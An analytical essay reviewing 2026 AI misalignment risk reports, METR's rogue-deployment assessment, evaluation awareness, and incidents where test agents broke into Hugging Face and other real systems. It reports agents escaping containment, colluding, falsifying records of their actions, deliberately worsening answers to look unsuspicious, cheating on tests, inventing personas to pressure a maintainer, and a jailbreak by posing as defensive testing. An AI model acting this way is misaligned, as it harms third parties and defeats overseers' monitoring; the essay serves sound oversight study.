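Anthropic uses "hidden abilities" to mean a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that the company relies on. In tests, the models were bad at reasoning without leaving a written trace and at acting without attracting attention. Mowshowitz thinks the first claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model with such abilities might hide them during a test. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument.

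The other claims depend heavily on this one. Seeing no sign of severe misalignment is good evidence of its absence only if the models could not have hidden it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic is 95% sure of the first claim. If the claim is true, there is a 1% chance that a model has a severe hidden misalignment and a 10% chance that safeguards then fail. If it is false, those chances are 10% and 80%. The total chance of a severe misalignment that safeguards fail to contain is then about 0.5%, and about four fifths of that comes from the 5% chance that the first claim is wrong.

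The second claim is the easiest to check because it concerns behaviour people have seen. Anthropic thinks that its models misbehave because they try too hard to complete their assigned task, and that the harm falls well short of catastrophe. Mowshowitz agrees about catastrophic harm but worries that Anthropic is too confident that the known misbehaviour is unsystematic.

For the third claim, Anthropic argues that earlier models showed no sign of severe misalignment, that deliberately misaligned models were easy to recognise, and that its tests found no severe misalignment in the new models. Together these arguments are weaker than their number suggests, because most of them assume that a misaligned model would show detectable signs of it. Mowshowitz still agrees with the claim, because misalignment that appeared in many situations would be hard to miss.

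That reasoning does not work for misalignment that appears only in rare situations. A model might behave well on ordinary tasks but badly when it has a lot of power, or when it is confident that nobody is testing it. Anthropic is less sure of its fourth claim than of its third. Mowshowitz thinks the fourth claim is probably true but finds the arguments for it weak. He also doubts that this rare kind of misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, and suggests that it may be more dangerous. This seems right, because the rare situations could be the ones in which a model can do the most damage.

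The fifth claim depends partly on Anthropic's argument that a model would have to try harmful actions many times, that many of the attempts would happen where the company is watching, and that it would catch at least one. If each attempt has a 20% chance of being noticed, ten attempts have an 89% chance of at least one being noticed. But that calculation assumes the chances are independent. If the monitoring has a gap, like the one on the contractors' platforms, it may miss all ten attempts for the same reason.

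Mowshowitz rejects the sixth claim. He argues that nobody is likely to have dealt with a pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. This is a good objection to relying on monitoring, but it is less convincing for barriers that work without anyone suspecting the model, such as limits on which systems it can reach. Anthropic says only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work against such a misalignment, so its argument depends mostly on the misalignment being very improbable.

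He also rejects the seventh claim, with better reasons. Anthropic chose eight pathways and then explained why each was unlikely. The list would be better evidence about unforeseen dangers if Anthropic had designed its defences without knowing what was on it, just as an exam is a better test of students who haven't seen the questions. The breakdown of OpenAI's controls in the summer fits poorly into a list of deliberate acts, because Mowshowitz describes the harm it did as mostly incidental.

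### Why the rating rose

Anthropic concluded that its claims, taken at face value, still supported a risk verdict of "very low". It chose "low" because uncertainty had increased, largely due to the summer's cybersecurity incidents, in which AI agents had broken into real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic said it made the change "in an abundance of caution".

The increase was justified, but calling it "caution" is misleading. Anthropic defines risk as expected harm, and uncertainty about whether its argument is sound counts toward that harm. In the invented example, if Anthropic's confidence in the first claim falls from 95% to 90%, the total chance of an uncontained misalignment rises from about 0.5% to 0.9%. The risk nearly doubles even though Anthropic's best guess about the models stays the same. A company that treats such an increase as optional could later reverse it without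 having learned anything new about its models.

Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating. He points out that the eighth claim required it anyway, because the total risk cannot be "very low" if the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment alone is "low".

The incidents also bear on the claim that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour. Models had been able to reach the internet during tests that should have been sealed off, and Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after the events at OpenAI. Mowshowitz asks how the company can be so sure that it would notice something worse. Anthropic's answer in August was incomplete, because it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a separate incident involving Mythos 5 during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) still listed that review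 as planned. A developer should preferably read the records of the known cases before giving a verdict on known misalignment, or at least say how the rating might change once it has read them.

### METR's October review

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of a risk report, but it had not requested one when the August report came out. METR did review the misalignment section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises the result as METR questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

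For its spring reviews, METR had more information, including passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A reviewer who has only the report can check whether the conclusion follows from the stated facts, but has little way to tell whether Anthropic left out a fact that would weaken it. This is a serious limitation because most of the August claims depend on tests, training records and monitoring data that only Anthropic holds.

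Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the October review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the process. The power to veto still weakens the evidence somewhat, because the public would probably never have seen a review that Anthropic blocked. But Anthropic had let METR publish its harsh review in May, which suggests it does not routinely block criticism. METR expects different terms in future because Anthropic has announced a new arrangement that gives independent evaluators more access.

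METR has repeatedly accepted Anthropic's verdict while criticising the argument for it. Its reviews are therefore better evidence that the models were low-risk than that Anthropic's method can detect a high-risk model. In the spring, METR agreed partly because it judged that the models were not yet capable enough to pose a high risk, and because there had been no serious incidents. More capable models and the summer's incidents have weakened both reasons, so the verdict now depends more on Anthropic's own argument than it did a year ago.

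### When models recognise a test

Several of Anthropic's claims depend on a model behaving in tests as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, could make that assumption false. A misaligned model could behave well whenever it suspected a test, and its results would look the same as a safe model's.

In February Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 reasoned about being tested roughly as often as Opus 4.5 did. This reasoning had a moderate effect on its behaviour, mainly on how willing it was to go along with harmful instructions. Anthropic did not think the effect hid important problems. It had improved its tests, used tools that examine the model's internals, and watched how the model behaved in early real use.

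Evaluation awareness has since increased. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that, in 43% of its test transcripts, Anthropic found signs inside the model that this awareness had affected a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 96% and 43% figures are compatible because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on it.

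A dangerous model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test can be caught only in scenarios it believes are real. Suppose it would misbehave in 1% of those. If it believed 1,000 test scenarios were real, testers would almost certainly catch it at least once. If it suspected a test in 96% of them, only 40 useful scenarios would remain, and the chance of catching it would fall to 33%. Testers would then need 25,000 scenarios to restore the original chance.

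This calculation is pessimistic because considering that a situation might be a test is much weaker than being sure of it. A model that always suspects a test may also behave well in real use. But developers should not count on that, because real work will often contain details that are hard to fake.

Awareness can also lead to harm, because a model may go along with a harmful request if it thinks the situation is fictional. This would make the model look worse in tests than in real use. In the incidents that contributed to the August rating, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation but was connected to the internet, so its attacks reached real systems. Developers therefore need to know whether awareness makes behaviour better or worse, and by how much.

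Cheema complains that Anthropic provides almost no estimate of either for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic argued in August that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz objects that awareness would undermine them much more if the model were dangerously misaligned. He is right to separate the two cases. Measurements on a well-behaved model may show that awareness has little effect, because the model has no bad behavior to conceal, but the tests are needed to detect a misaligned model, which might conceal its behavior.

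Anthropic kept its risk rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed. But he complained that decisions about each new model are "a function of vibes". In his account, Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees that the numbers have gone up a little, and then decides whether that is enough to matter. He thinks this process usually leads to good decisions, but doubts that it would catch a sudden change in time.

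Anthropic could use data it already has to make the next rating depend less on impressions. It could compare the model's rate of misbehaviour in the 43% of transcripts where awareness affected a choice with the rate in the other 57%. The scenarios in the two groups would differ, so it would also need to test more and less realistic versions of the same scenario. If misbehaviour became more common as the scenarios became more realistic, "low" would be too favourable a rating, even if the average score had not changed.

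## METR's assessment of agents inside four AI companies

When Anthropic rates the risk from its own models, it chooses the questions and holds most of the evidence. In early 2026 METR took a different approach by assessing AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to the most capable models it had internally, including the reasoning they write before they act, and shared confidential information about how its staff used and monitored AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each company and published its overall findings in May 2026 as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The findings describe the agents in use between 16 February and 16 March.

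The report is about rogue deployments, which METR defines as sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to fix some code, and the agent might use the engineer's account to start more agents on the company's computers. METR asked whether agents could start such a deployment, and whether it would survive once the company investigated and tried to shut it down.

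METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions agents can take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. A rogue deployment needs all three, so an evaluator can rule it out by showing that any one is missing.

### Means

METR tested what the agents could do with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. It also considered how the companies used agents and how well agents had performed in real work. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, they recreated complex programs without seeing the original code. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth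 or anticipating an opponent.

Those weaknesses matter because a rogue deployment has to stay hidden to last. David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks working inside Anthropic, collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past its monitoring. Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance at telling the effective strategies from the ineffective ones, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. Agents that tried to hide something made obvious mistakes, such as disguising commands in ways that made them more conspicuous.

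The strategy test included only 32 strategies, so a model that classified exactly half of them correctly could still have a true accuracy as high as 68%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But 80,000 Hours describes a separate test that supports the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4.7 was given four days, internet access and $5,000, and told to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of four runs.

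### Motive and over-eager task completion

METR drew its evidence on motive mainly from incidents. It collected these from system cards, private reports by the companies and its own tests, in which agents often cheated. METR compared the incidents by how far an agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it had done to avoid detection. It also considered what behaviour the companies' training might reward. It put little weight on benchmarks of bad tendencies or on staged demonstrations, which is sensible because models often suspect that they are being tested.

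METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. On a sufficiently hard version of one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another case, a model obtained the answer key and then deliberately made its answer worse, reasoning that a perfect score might look suspicious.

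The 80% figure is not typical of everyday use. Companies report much less cheating in their system cards, and 80,000 Hours explains that the rate gets that high only when tasks are very difficult or impossible. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the model before it.

One could object that all this shows agents being over-eager to complete tasks rather than having a motive to go rogue. Anthropic explains its own models' misbehaviour in much the same way. Glyn Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), which is about later incidents, calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the important issues.

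METR concedes that, outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. But its test of motive is only whether agents might attempt harmful actions, and an agent can do that just to finish a task. Agents usually have limited computing power, so taking more without permission could help them succeed. In a minor case of this kind, Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular AI model through an account that turned out to have no credit left. It noted that the scoring program checked only the output, then went online and used a free model instead.

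METR's answer is convincing for small rogue deployments, because a company that doesn't know what is running on its computers has a problem whether the agent was seeking power or trying to complete a task. It is less convincing for large, lasting deployments, because an agent that takes computing power to finish a task has no obvious reason to keep it for months or to resist a shutdown. METR did not need to settle this in the spring, because it judged that agents lacked the means for a lasting deployment. Once agents have the means, their motives will matter much more. So far, the main reassurance about those motives is that nobody has seen an agent seek long-term power outside a staged test.

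### Opportunity

METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. It also found that Rein, playing a misaligned model, could disable or fool Anthropic's monitors with modest effort.

A real model would have found it harder than Rein did to evade the monitors, because it would have had to write down its plans. METR learned from the companies that their most capable models could not reason at length without putting the reasoning into words, which a monitor can read. If monitors had been able to read Rein's notes, they would have caught him almost immediately. Rein expected that a misaligned Claude might get away with any single action, but that Anthropic would discover it within days, or at most weeks, because it would need many actions to achieve anything significant.

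Some safeguards don't depend on monitoring. 80,000 Hours reports that at Anthropic and OpenAI, two people have to approve any access to a model's weights. An agent using one employee's account would therefore need someone else's approval to copy a model out of the company.

### Whether this was already a risk

METR concluded that the agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments" but "did not have the means to make them highly robust".

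METR's first conclusion is that it could not dismiss the possibility, and it gave no probability. Its second conclusion is much firmer, since it rules something out because agents lacked an ability. 80,000 Hours misses this difference when it reports that models "now have" the means, motive and opportunity. METR had found that they plausibly had them, and nobody had observed an actual rogue deployment of the kind it described.

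"Highly robust" also needs explanation. In its progress report, METR wrote that agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Both statements assume that the company has noticed something and is trying hard to deal with it, so they are less reassuring about a small deployment that nobody is looking for.

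Whether the agents already posed a risk therefore depends on how severe the harm has to be.

| Possible harm | METR's findings for February and March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents secretly use some of the company's computing power | Plausible |
| A small deployment prepares the way for later sabotage | Possible at Anthropic, but Rein expected the company to find and reverse most of it |
| A large deployment stays hidden during an active investigation | Beyond the agents' abilities |
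| A deployment survives a high-priority effort to shut it down | Beyond the agents' abilities |

A company's security team would consider the problem in the first row a risk already and want to fix it. Someone concerned only with catastrophe could conclude from the same findings that the agents were not yet dangerous, at least not in this way. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article by a campaign group, treats METR's findings as evidence of a present problem while acknowledging that current agents could not directly take over. The disagreement is mostly about which harm counts, and more testing would not resolve it.

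METR's verdict on severe harm amounts to "not yet", but it covers only rogue deployments. Agents can also do serious damage without staying hidden or surviving a shutdown. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that OpenAI had started.

### Judging a company at a date

METR had been working towards this kind of assessment for more than a year. In January 2025 it argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing models before release is not enough, because developers may already be using them internally. By November, according to its *Progress Report* (2025), it was planning to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into a verdict on the industry.

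Tests done for a model's release miss any model that a company uses but does not sell. Anthropic's Model 2 is a later example. Such tests also provide little information about opportunity, which depends on how closely each company restricts and monitors its agents.

Assessing the systems a company has on a given date also makes it harder for the company to attribute the risk to a future model. A developer releasing a model can say that the danger will come with the next one, even if its own engineers have been using the next one for weeks. METR asked about the strongest agents each company had during a particular month, which included any unreleased model that was already writing the company's code. A company could still say that the danger would come with a model it had not yet trained.

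This works only if somebody repeats the assessment. Otherwise it will not cover any model that a company finishes after 16 March, and people will treat its conclusion about the earlier agents as another reason not to worry about later ones.

### How long the verdict lasts

METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months. A fairly small gain in reliability could cause this, because a rogue deployment has to avoid many different mistakes to last, such as losing its access or leaving inconsistent records. Suppose it has to get 50 steps right in a row. If it succeeds at each one 95% of the time, it has about an 8% chance of getting through all 50. At 99%, the chance is about 61%. This calculation treats the steps as independent, which they would not really be, and companies can improve their defences in the meantime.

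METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. No second report had appeared by 5 December, judging by METR's *Updates* page in late November and its home page on that date. METR published narrower work on two of the four companies in the autumn. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. METR also assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

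METR's conclusions about all four companies are therefore almost nine months old. Small rogue deployments are at least as plausible now as they were in March, unless safeguards have improved faster than agents have. METR also found that agents could not make such deployments highly robust, but this is weak evidence about today's agents because METR expected the situation to change within months.

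Even if the assessment is repeated on schedule, the risk might change too quickly for it to stay current. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a period of months, because AI systems might suddenly start to speed up their own development. Cotra led the METR assessment with Hjalmar Wijk, but was giving a personal view.

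### What the companies could withhold

The four companies had no right to approve the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. By contrast, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review of the company's misalignment claims. But METR also disclosed several ways the four companies could influence what the public learned.

Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved some of its confidential information for the report. The companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR admitted that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It was selective about which redactions it challenged and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims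 that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. One reader commented below METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

Companies could leave the assessment without the public knowing, which limits how far METR's verdict generalises. If a fifth company had joined, received alarming results and left, the public could have read the same report about the other four. Companies that agree to such an assessment and stay to the end are probably more careful than average, so the findings are weak evidence about developers that did not take part.

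The companies' redactions mainly make METR's verdict harder for readers to check. Readers cannot tell, for example, whether METR tested Claude Mythos Preview. The redactions did not affect METR's own judgement, because it saw the evidence before the companies removed anything.

METR needs the companies' goodwill, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Its finding about small rogue deployments is more credible because METR published it despite that pressure. The reassuring finding deserves somewhat more suspicion, but it depends on agents having poor judgement and being bad at long, messy projects, which the companies are unlikely to want to advertise.

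Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and notice when an evaluator has been too friendly. She considers the companies' own safety claims too vague to verify. The terms for METR's November review of Anthropic partly met this aim. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

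Better terms help only with companies that agree to an assessment. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* points out that no US federal framework requires developers to let independent assessors examine these internal risks, so a company that expects a bad verdict can decline.

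## Attacks on real computers by AI systems

In the spring of 2026 METR found it plausible that AI agents could start small operations of their own inside a company, although nobody had seen one. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers during a test. Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had both disclosed attacks by agents in their own tests. Hackers had also used Claude for espionage in 2025. All these attacks hit real people or organisations, so we know the systems were capable of them without having to infer it from a benchmark. It is harder to say how often such systems would attack anyone in ordinary use, and how severe the attacks could be.

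### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack organisations. According to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to get into about 30 of them, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a few cases. To get past Claude's safeguards, the hackers pretended that the work was defensive testing by a cybersecurity firm.

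Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work on its own. Some security researchers doubted this. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe that these attackers could get so much more out of a model than everyone else does. Others complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that outsiders could use to check its account, and that the group had mostly used well-known hacking tools. Anthropic also admitted that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up.

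The critics are right that the percentage is a poor measure of uplift. Hackers automated much of this work before language models existed, so Claude may have replaced ordinary software as well as people. To measure what Claude added, we would need to know how many organisations the same group would have attacked, and how many it would have broken into, without it. If only human labour limited the number of operations, and people now do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many. In the invented power-grid example, that many extra attempts would put the system over its limit even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed.

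Even if Claude did much less than Anthropic thought, it took part in real attacks while it was on sale with its safeguards on. It therefore already posed a risk by the end of 2025, at least for espionage. The 2026 cases are different because the testers had removed or reduced the safeguards and nobody had asked the models to attack real targets.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store, and from there they reached the internet.

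OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and about 700 that joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The public could already use that model, but with safeguards that OpenAI had switched off in the test copies.

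The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also got into an account on another service and into systems belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the intrusion (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

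OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, KQED reports, and had locked the agents out by 13 July. About a week after the breach, OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Meanwhile, agents had also attacked OpenAI and gained full control of a group of its research computers. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop them. The company found no effect on its customers' data.

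### What the agents were trying to do

Many ExploitGym tasks may be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents that could not find the intended solution started looking for ways to cheat.

The agents soon worked out the right answers by another route. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scoring program would also check their method. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and much less to steal answers. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions as a motive, but agrees that many agents kept attacking after they had the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the agents could have received full marks days earlier by submitting the answers they already had.

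Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Most joined anyway, because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they tended to help other agents. A few refused. One stopped to consider whether it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

At least a fifth of the agents in METR's data showed an interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The experiments were small, and in the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not a human. This is a little reassuring about their motives but less so about oversight, because a falsified record would also mislead a person reading it.

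The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. Sol was one of the models that took part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it lied about what it found. OpenAI also limited the inquiry to seven questions, none of which covered whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One reader objected to these terms in a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, and wanted AI companies to accept the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get. The objection is fair, but the restrictions probably did not distort METR's findings on motive much, since those findings are quite unflattering to OpenAI.

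### Anthropic's four cases

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reported three incidents. They involved six runs in all, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who found the incidents less impressive than OpenAI's. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

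In all four, the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open.

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a login from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
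- An internal research model broke into accounts belonging to outsiders, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

In July Anthropic described the first three attacks as closer to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed it was attacking a simulation. By September it instead attributed them to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model read the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said.

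The best evidence for this revision comes from rerunning the incidents with changes. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking at much the same rate. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, the clues should have made more difference. In the same kind of experiment, Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model had stopped partly by luck, since it continued in most reruns.

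Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no cooperation between agents and no aim beyond the assigned exercise. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where customers have not told Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are running.

### The UK test

AISI's case is the closest to a controlled measurement because AISI ran the same type of exercise many times and counted the failures. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents in a cybersecurity exercise took against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. These actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

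In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to put pressure on the volunteer who maintained the project, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The volunteer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed odd network traffic on 28 July and shut everything down within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being careful.

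AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. AISI thinks the agents were simply trying to finish and deception was a by-product. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly, so an impossible task is not the whole explanation. AISI could not determine when the agent understood that its actions were real.

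### Faulty tests or a real tendency

| | Espionage, 2025 | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did people want real targets attacked? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Safeguards | On, but deceived | Reduced | Off | Off |
| Internet access | Yes | Blocked, but agents got around it | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Known damage | A few break-ins | Servers breached, some private data taken | Data taken, records deleted | None found |
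| Who noticed first | Anthropic | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in old records | AISI |

*When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written by McKerchar for the security company Sophos, blames the 2026 cases on the tests. It treats the Hugging Face attack as more about failed containment than about the attacker, and draws the same lessons from Anthropic's cases. The testers told models to hack, removed the filters that would have stopped them and failed to block their routes out of the test environment. OpenAI has evidence for part of this. In a test it built afterwards, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

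Others think these same conditions reveal a model's tendencies. A model with good safeguards may never have the chance to misbehave, so its record reveals little about what it would do if they failed. On this view the tests worked, though not in the way planned. AISI says this behaviour is exactly what it exists to uncover, and Anthropic writes that Claude should behave appropriately when other layers of protection fail. METR wants companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated for their underlying motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

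The two readings mostly explain different things. An open internet connection explains how an attack could reach a real company, but not why a model continued after seeing signs that the company was real. The containment reading is strongest for Opus 4.7, which responded to signs that it lacked permission, and weakest for Mythos 5 and for the OpenAI agents that had written down that the attack was wrong. In those cases, better containment would have prevented the damage but not changed the models' tendency to continue.

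The hundredfold reduction matters a lot for judging ChatGPT, but the unprotected test systems were existing AI systems too. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents without these protections, and the result affected Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer for this test and had not agreed to any of it.

### Counting the runs without an attack

A list of incidents leaves out all the runs in which nothing happened. Anthropic's first search found six attacks in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. After finding the fourth incident, it widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and the total was seven attacking runs, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is about 3,000 times lower because Anthropic had added transcripts from other kinds of work, most of which gave Claude little opportunity to attack anyone, and not because the models had become safer.

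AISI's figures give a rate of 21% for Mythos 5. With only 43 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate under those conditions is about 10% to 36%. That range is too narrow because the runs were not independent, since one agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

The same model can therefore look very safe or very dangerous depending on which runs are included in the total. The right rate for ordinary use would come from tasks like those customers give a model, with the safeguards customers get, but nobody has published it. For a company planning another hacking test without safeguards, AISI's 21% is a much better guide than one in 69 million.

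The 700 OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were 3.5% of the total, if the company launched 20,000. But of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack took off, more than 90% joined. The agents were also copying each other, so the 700 attacks were closer to one large event than to 700 separate decisions. Most of the difference between the two rates comes from whether an agent had found the group, so a forecast based on agents working alone would have been far too low.

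If a hundredfold reduction applied here, the rate would fall from 3.5% to 0.035%, or 35 attacks per 100,000 tasks of this kind. However, few customers give a model such tasks.

The number of incidents is also uncertain. Anthropic's first search missed the January case because it left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The wider search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. But at 95% confidence, a search that finds four out of four known cases could still miss about half of all such cases. AISI has been searching its own archive and had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

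The delay affected at least one risk verdict. METR had endorsed Anthropic's February risk rating of Opus 4.6 partly because weeks of use had brought no major incident, but an early version of the model had broken into real systems in January. Knowing about the attack might not have changed the verdict, since it happened in a test and the released model had more training. But nobody had found the attack yet, so neither Anthropic nor METR could consider it, and the lack of known incidents was weaker evidence than it seemed.

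### What an incident proves

A successful attack on a real target shows that an AI system is able to carry one out. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got past a real company's defences through flaws that nobody had known about. A sceptic can no longer argue, as one could before July, that models do well on hacking tests because the tests are artificial. A low benchmark score would not now show that the system lacked the ability.

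It also proves some propensity to cause harm, since the models took harmful actions that nobody had requested, at least under the conditions of the test. Newer models seem to do this less. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The simulation may not predict real behaviour well, since the newer models attacked only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

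None of the cases shows that a catastrophe was close. The damage was modest, and the agents pursued test scores rather than lasting power. METR found that the agents paid less attention to Hugging Face when they found nothing there about the scorer, and many of their runs simply ended. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that existential risk gets more media attention than its likelihood deserves. However, some of the OpenAI agents began to collect access and credentials because these might help the group later, which is a step towards seeking power, though for a very small purpose.

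METR concluded in the spring that agents could not keep a rogue deployment going against a determined investigation, and these events are fairly consistent with that. People had launched OpenAI's agents, so this was not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense. Still, the agents organised themselves without permission for eleven days, and OpenAI stopped them soon after it began to investigate seriously. However, OpenAI had already wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and new agents had built another by 8 July.

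### Whether the attack was foreseeable

After the incidents, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models and restricted access to the research model behind most of the attack. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. It also cited the incidents when it raised its risk rating in August. That month, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena demanding that OpenAI answer questions about its oversight.

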